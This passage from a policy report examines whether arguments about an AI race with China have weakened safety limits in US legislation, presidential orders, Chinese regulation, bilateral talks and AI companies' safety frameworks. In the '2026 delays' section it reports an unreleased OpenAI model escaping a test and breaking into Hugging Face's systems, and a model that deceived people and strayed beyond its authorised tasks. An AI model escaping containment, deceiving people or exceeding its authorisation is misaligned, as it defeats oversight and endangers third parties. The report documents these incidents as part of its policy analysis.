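Neither vote is a good measure of support for the race argument. Most House members were deciding on taxes, and Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Opponents talked about protecting children, performers and the powers of the states. They could win without disputing anything Cruz's side had said about China, which suggests that worries about harm at home can outweigh a race argument.

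The ban's supporters kept trying to block state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had already launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

### Presidential orders

The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order had hampered American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision Trump had already made.

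The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by stating that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It proposed removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state rules and buying more AI for the armed forces. It also called for government experts to test the most advanced models for national security risks, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Officials who described AI as a race still wanted some safety measures, provided those measures served national security.

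The clearest case of a race argument weakening a safety measure dates from May and June 2026. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, describes an order that would have let the government test powerful new models 90 days before release, if companies volunteered them. Trump cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand, telling reporters "We're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Two weeks later he signed a version with 30 days instead of 90.

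Trump's own explanation is good evidence but not proof. He could have had other reasons, such as pressure from companies, and cited China because it sounded better. Competition with China also doesn't explain why he signed the second version. Sheehan says the order was a response to the cybersecurity risks of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, so fear of the technology may have revived the order after talk of China had stopped it.

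The change might also have been a reasonable response to a real threat. Edelman cited estimates that put the American lead at between three and 18 months. A 90-day wait would use up all of a three-month lead and a sixth of an 18-month one. A 30-day wait would use up a third or an eighteenth. The actual loss would be smaller, because companies can develop the next model while the government tests the last one.

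### September 2026

On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). This is an extreme case of the race framing, since by that logic no safety rule could be worth keeping if it put the U.S. lead at risk. Days later the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that the administration flatly rejected the idea, citing the race with China.

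Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson also gave reasons that do not depend on a race with China. Basu reports that Trump said "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. Johnson said he would recall the House and hold a vote if Congress had the solution, but warned against rushing into rules that it did not yet understand. He proposed that Trump, congressional leaders and the company heads meet to agree on an approach.

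Other politicians backed limits on AI while the same warnings about China were circulating. The Senate Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar worked on a plan to require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks. The Republican senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison.

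Politicians on both sides of the argument over safety rules believe the US is in an AI race, so that belief alone can't explain which side they take. At a Senate hearing in June, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026). The Republican Jim Banks said no contest mattered more for the country's future.

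### China's own rules

China began regulating AI in 2021 and has since issued more than half a dozen binding national rules. Under its 2023 rule on generative AI, a company must register its model with the government and test it before releasing it to the public. Testers ask the model thousands of questions about sensitive subjects, such as age discrimination or subverting the state, and it must answer at least 90% of them correctly. Sheehan reports that some companies waited months for approval and others abandoned generative AI for industrial products.

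When the rule took effect, the best Chinese models were far behind American ones. By early 2025 they had largely caught up. Sheehan does not think regulation caused this. He credits China's researchers and large technology companies, and the country's habit of issuing narrow rules quickly and revising them.

China's experience shows that a country can impose burdensome pre-release tests and still catch up, though Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without them. Most of the early rules aimed at censorship, so they were not safety constraints in this report's sense. A government may accept delays to maintain political control that it would not accept to prevent accidents. More recent rules are closer to safety constraints, covering AI agents, companion chatbots and labels on AI-generated content.

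The perceived race may also influence Chinese policy. The Carnegie Endowment, where Sheehan works, describes Chinese AI policy as shifting between control and growth when China's view of its own technological and economic position changes. If leaders loosen rules when they feel behind and tighten them when they feel secure, that would fit the theory that information about a rival weakens limits, but it would also fit ordinary economic management.

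### Race arguments for controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These limits legally constrain American companies, which lose sales, and the argument for them was the race with China.

Opponents of the controls have also appealed to the race with China, but with a different idea of what winning means. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips, called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks said that winning means the world runs on American technology, so he preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips.

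By November 2026 the restrictive view had gained ground. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department further limited Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in data centres abroad. Rivalry also leads to calls for better security at AI companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American models. Better security protects a lead in AI and also keeps dangerous models away from criminals.

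### Talks between rivals

Bessent, who made some of the starkest statements about losing to China, also led the American side in talks with Beijing. In May he said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that China wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He offered to discuss "shared risks" eight days after saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

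The talks produced some modest results:

- In September the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, though their summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
- In November Bessent said that a new dialogue would share testing methods and include a direct alert channel for serious incidents, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.
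- Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed, by Bessent's account, that a human must be involved before either side launches a major military operation.

Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why it was possible. Neither side gives up much under it unless one wants to let AI start a war, and the same is true of the red line on nuclear launch decisions that almost all the security practitioners supported. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). During the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

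China did not always favour limits. In September its foreign ministry rejected the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", which shows that a government can oppose a slowdown without describing AI development as a race.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, does not expect a binding agreement for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would exchange testing methods. He argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume there are none. If so, better information could help each side keep its unilateral limits. Similarly, players in the laboratory race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it.

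An American race framing may also weaken support for limits in China. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just when the American plan came out. One Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one secondhand remark, but it describes an effect that studies of a single country would miss.

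### Fewer signatures on military AI

Since 2023, governments have held summits on responsible military AI that end with non-binding declarations. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the 2024 declaration in Seoul. China had endorsed the first declaration but did not sign this one. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. The United States, China, Russia and Israel refused.

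Hiebert attributes the decline to military powers that want AI weapons without restrictions. The American position fits this view, since in January the Pentagon had ordered officials to eliminate "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. But the country also had a new government, which distrusted international agreements on many subjects unrelated to China.

Competition between great powers can't directly explain why more than 25 other signatures disappeared, because most of those countries are not contenders in an AI race. Some may have wanted to stay on good terms with Washington, or seen little point in signing if the countries with the largest armed forces did not. The third declaration also tried to put the principles of the first two into practice, and support for limits often falls when they become more specific.

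### The case for racing

People who think the race is real can make a strong case against American safety constraints without dismissing safety. Suppose that advanced AI gives the leading country a large and lasting military advantage. American law binds only companies it can reach. If it delays them by six months while Chinese companies keep going, the world's most powerful AI may come from developers that American inspectors cannot visit. The risk of an accident would then be no lower, and an authoritarian government would hold the military advantage.

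A lead can also leave room for caution. In Armstrong's model, a larger gap between the leader and its rivals lets the leader take more precautions, and Bessent claims that the American lead brought China into talks. Amodei argued in 2024 that democracies should scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the best chips. Losing the lead may also be harder to reverse than delaying a safety law, which Congress can still pass next year.

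Sheehan replies that the proposals Washington is seriously considering are far lighter than China's rules, and he thinks money, researchers and computing power matter much more to who leads. His argument is persuasive for a voluntary 30-day test but weak for a complete pause by American companies alone, which could give away the lead.

Transformer questions whether China is running the same race. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore" paths to it. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Defenders of racing can answer that plans change and that catching up costs less than leading. Even Sheehan, who warns against an unrealistic picture of China's aims, wrote in July 2026 of an "accelerating race" between the two countries.

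Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. If people lose control of the technology, no country wins. The dispute here depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. A person who puts the chance of losing control at 1% and the chance of Chinese dominance at 40% can reasonably accept risks that someone with the opposite estimates would refuse.

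### Did the argument change the outcome?

| Decision | Use of the race argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Against required testing | Vetoed, for a different stated reason |
| Biden's AI order, 2025 | Against it, after the repeal | Repealed, as promised in 2024 |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | For the ban | Removed by the Senate |
| Testing order, 2026 | Against it | Notice cut from 90 days to 30 |
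| Chip export limits, 2022 and 2026 | On both sides | Adopted, then tightened |

The evidence best fits the opening section's explanation that opponents of regulation borrow the race argument. Zuckerberg used it against rules on facial recognition, and Sacks used it to defend a repeal that his party had already promised. Abiri notes that technology companies cited competitive necessity to oppose regulation before AI became the issue.

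This explanation doesn't fit everyone. OpenAI relied heavily on the race argument in 2025, but its leaders endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, even though China was still in the race. Evidently, some people who use the argument are not permanently opposed to limits.

If the threat from China drove policy, safety rules should loosen when China gets closer to the United States in AI and tighten when it falls back. The dates loosely fit this pattern, since the repeal came as DeepSeek caught up and the testing order came after American companies had regained some of their advantage. But the repeal had already been promised, and Trump cited the American lead as a reason to delay the testing order.

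The clearest evidence of an effect would be someone who favoured a rule, heard the race argument and then stopped supporting the rule. The testing order comes closest, because Trump had been about to sign it. No such change is on record for the other decisions, and Mike Rogers moved in the opposite direction after Amodei's warning.

Recorded decisions don't include the bills that nobody drafted. Samm Sacks describes it as an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything will get it done. Advocates of agreements with China can also be attacked for it. When Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing". A legislator who expects that reaction may never propose a mutual limit.

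## AI companies' safety commitments and what rivals do

The heads of AI companies can adopt or drop a safety limit without waiting for a legislature. Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will have in place before they train or release a model with those abilities. Each company writes its own framework, which limits only that company. Several include a clause on what the company will do if a rival is less careful.

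### If a rival is less careful

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sorts abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons into two levels, "High" and "Critical." Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the new framework, including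 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, singled out this clause.

A footnote in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar clause. If a competitor reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic reasoned that it would itself be adding little to the risk, and "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

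The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was less specific. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

| Framework | What would trigger a change | What the company promised in return |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm it, announce it, avoid adding much risk, stay more protective |
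| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival reaches a danger level without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |

All three clauses depend mainly on how careful the rival is, so they are closer to reciprocity than to race reasoning. A rival with a better model and good safeguards would not trigger any of them.

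The argument for letting a company lower its safeguards when rivals do is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's unguarded model, safeguards on another company's model prevent little. But a company that loses control of its own AI creates a new danger, however careless its competitors have been. Each company that lowers its safeguards also gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

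### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, committed the company to holding back models it could not make safe enough. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that its commitment to pause would no longer apply if the company believed it was not ahead of its competitors.

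Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

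The new policy commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could automate AI research, in two situations:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor with such a model is careful.** It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

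The first commitment depends on rivals' capabilities, which is race reasoning. It follows the idea in Armstrong's model that a wide gap between competitors leaves room for caution. The second commitment is reciprocal. If the companies are equally capable and one of them is careless, neither commitment applies.

The second commitment is also less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are careful is 51% with three competitors and 33% with five. Anthropic must also have strong evidence that its competitors are careful, and they may not publish it.

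Anthropic's weakening of its earlier promise is the best evidence so far that beliefs about rivals can reduce support for a limit among people who had favoured it. The company had adopted the promise voluntarily and kept a version of it for more than two years, so it was not a longtime opponent of the rule with a new argument against it. But it also had more customers and revenue to lose from a pause in 2026 than in 2023, and a company would rather cite rivals than money as its reason.

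Anthropic was also acting on a forecast, because by its own account the situation in which it paused and others did not "has not yet arisen". Its argument is not an arms race framing in the strict sense, since it doesn't depend on a foreign enemy or a prize for the winner and would apply equally to a careless competitor in the same city.

Anthropic loosened some of its safety rules for reasons unrelated to rivals, so a loosened rule is not necessarily an effect of the race. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full safety assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025 it decided that one security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that they added little to the risks the standard covered.

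Reactions to the 2026 rewrite were divided. Mowshowitz wrote in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic. It argued in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

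Anthropic's new policy makes it harder for staff to use the race argument casually. If the company goes ahead with a model mainly because other companies' systems already pose similar risks, its board and an outside trust must approve the decision, and the company must explain how it compared itself with competitors. Other decisions need approval only from the chief executive and one designated officer.

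### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to companies setting these thresholds at all. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to be the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and the public's representatives should decide how much to accept.

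Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies justify lower safety standards by pointing to a race with China and to speculative existential risks. They also accuse the industry of loosening the meaning of engineering terms such as "safety case", so that a system can appear to meet a standard it has not met. In their view, this would make the United States less secure, because adversaries could exploit unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure.

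The history that Khlaaf and Myers West recount undercuts a simple link between rivalry and weak standards. Starr developed his methods during the nuclear arms race and approved of Truman's use of the atomic bomb, yet he did not conclude that the Soviet threat justified accepting more accidents. Khlaaf and Myers West also do not measure whether talk of China changed anyone's risk threshold. Clauses in the companies' safety commitments support part of their case, since these clauses let a company lower its own requirements in response to a competitor's actions without first asking a public body.

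### Delays in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the companies held back more than one would expect from their written commitments. In July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, another model in development, might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. The company also introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the model that escaped had no such monitoring because OpenAI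 had underestimated it.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety lead, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal found that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

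These faults would also have annoyed paying customers, so OpenAI gave up less by shelving the model than it would have by shelving a reliable one. OpenAI's August announcement attributed the decision to the accident and the model's abilities, and did not mention competitors or China. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

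On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and said no incident had prompted the decision.

Amodei did mention rivals, but to show how much the delay would set Anthropic back. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. By the logic of its own policy, Anthropic could have cited those narrow margins as a reason not to wait.

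In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the delay on its own would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and competitors did not have to stop. This fits Gan's model, in which a company that slows down alone gets only part of the benefit. The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so better security or alignment in the finished model would be a separate gain.

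Outsiders also can't know what schedule Anthropic would have followed otherwise. Its competitors now have an example of a company that waited during a close race, and the behavior of the paid players who copied their opponents' moves suggests that such examples could influence what competitors do.

### A limit that competitors could share

On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman suggested that companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise it only after showing adequate safeguards, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman still credited competition with progress in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and recognised that countries see the most capable AI as vital to their security.

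Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for common limits a week earlier. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said an arms race was his biggest worry. He believed that companies wanted to slow down, but that a company that did so alone might hand control of the technology to whoever didn't. In February, Kaplan had used nearly the same reason to justify dropping a one-sided limit.

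#### The law on competition

Antitrust law protects customers from agreements between competitors, which makes a pact of this kind risky. Companies that jointly decide to hold back a better product may look like a cartel. A company that holds back alone does not run this risk, so the law favours one-sided limits, even though these put a company at the greatest disadvantage to its rivals.

In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In a November survey by the US Chamber of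 Commerce, a business group, most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A law would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same rule have not conspired. Amodei's November essay proposed principles for such a law, including compulsory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But the Trump administration had already rejected a slowdown, and an American law would not bind Chinese companies. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards led by the United States. China might distrust such a plan, as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan.

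#### A number to agree on

A shared limit also needs a measure that everyone trusts. Pachocki proposed perplexity, arguing that companies can game ordinary benchmarks more easily. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the text that actually came next. A model that gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four each time has a perplexity of 4, and a lower number is better. OpenAI published its own scores over time.

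Kaplan replied that companies can game perplexity too and that it does not track a model's full range of abilities. A company could stop pretraining at the agreed limit and then use later training, in which the model practises tasks for rewards, to make it much better at hacking or research without improving its perplexity. Companies would also have to agree on a secret test text, because models are unusually good at predicting text they have already seen, and on a common unit for measuring perplexity, because models divide text into pieces of different sizes.

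Anthropic preferred to compare several measures at once, which would be harder to game but also harder to agree on. It still published its own perplexity scores by early December. The choice of measure likely matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's models, joint restraint lasts only if companies can catch cheating in time to respond.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic kept a different limit in 2026, seeking assurances that the armed forces would not use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon penalised the company by labelling it a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might endanger military systems. City AM had reported in February that Anthropic's rivals had signed broader agreements with the Pentagon, so officials had other suppliers.

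The courts disagreed about the label. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

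In a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 American adults for ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, 50% called penalties against Anthropic government overreach and 35% called them necessary for national security. Support for company limits fell as the question became more specific. While 67% thought technology companies had a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, 53% would let companies rule out uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Among Republicans, support fell from 65% to 43%. The survey also found that 71% wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons, even if it never used them.

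Rivalry with China was at most part of the government's case. The appeals court majority accepted a different argument, that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Pentagon's January strategy warned about moving too slowly, so officials were also thinking about speed. But a defence ministry that wanted full control over its tools could have made the same demand of Anthropic even without a foreign rival.
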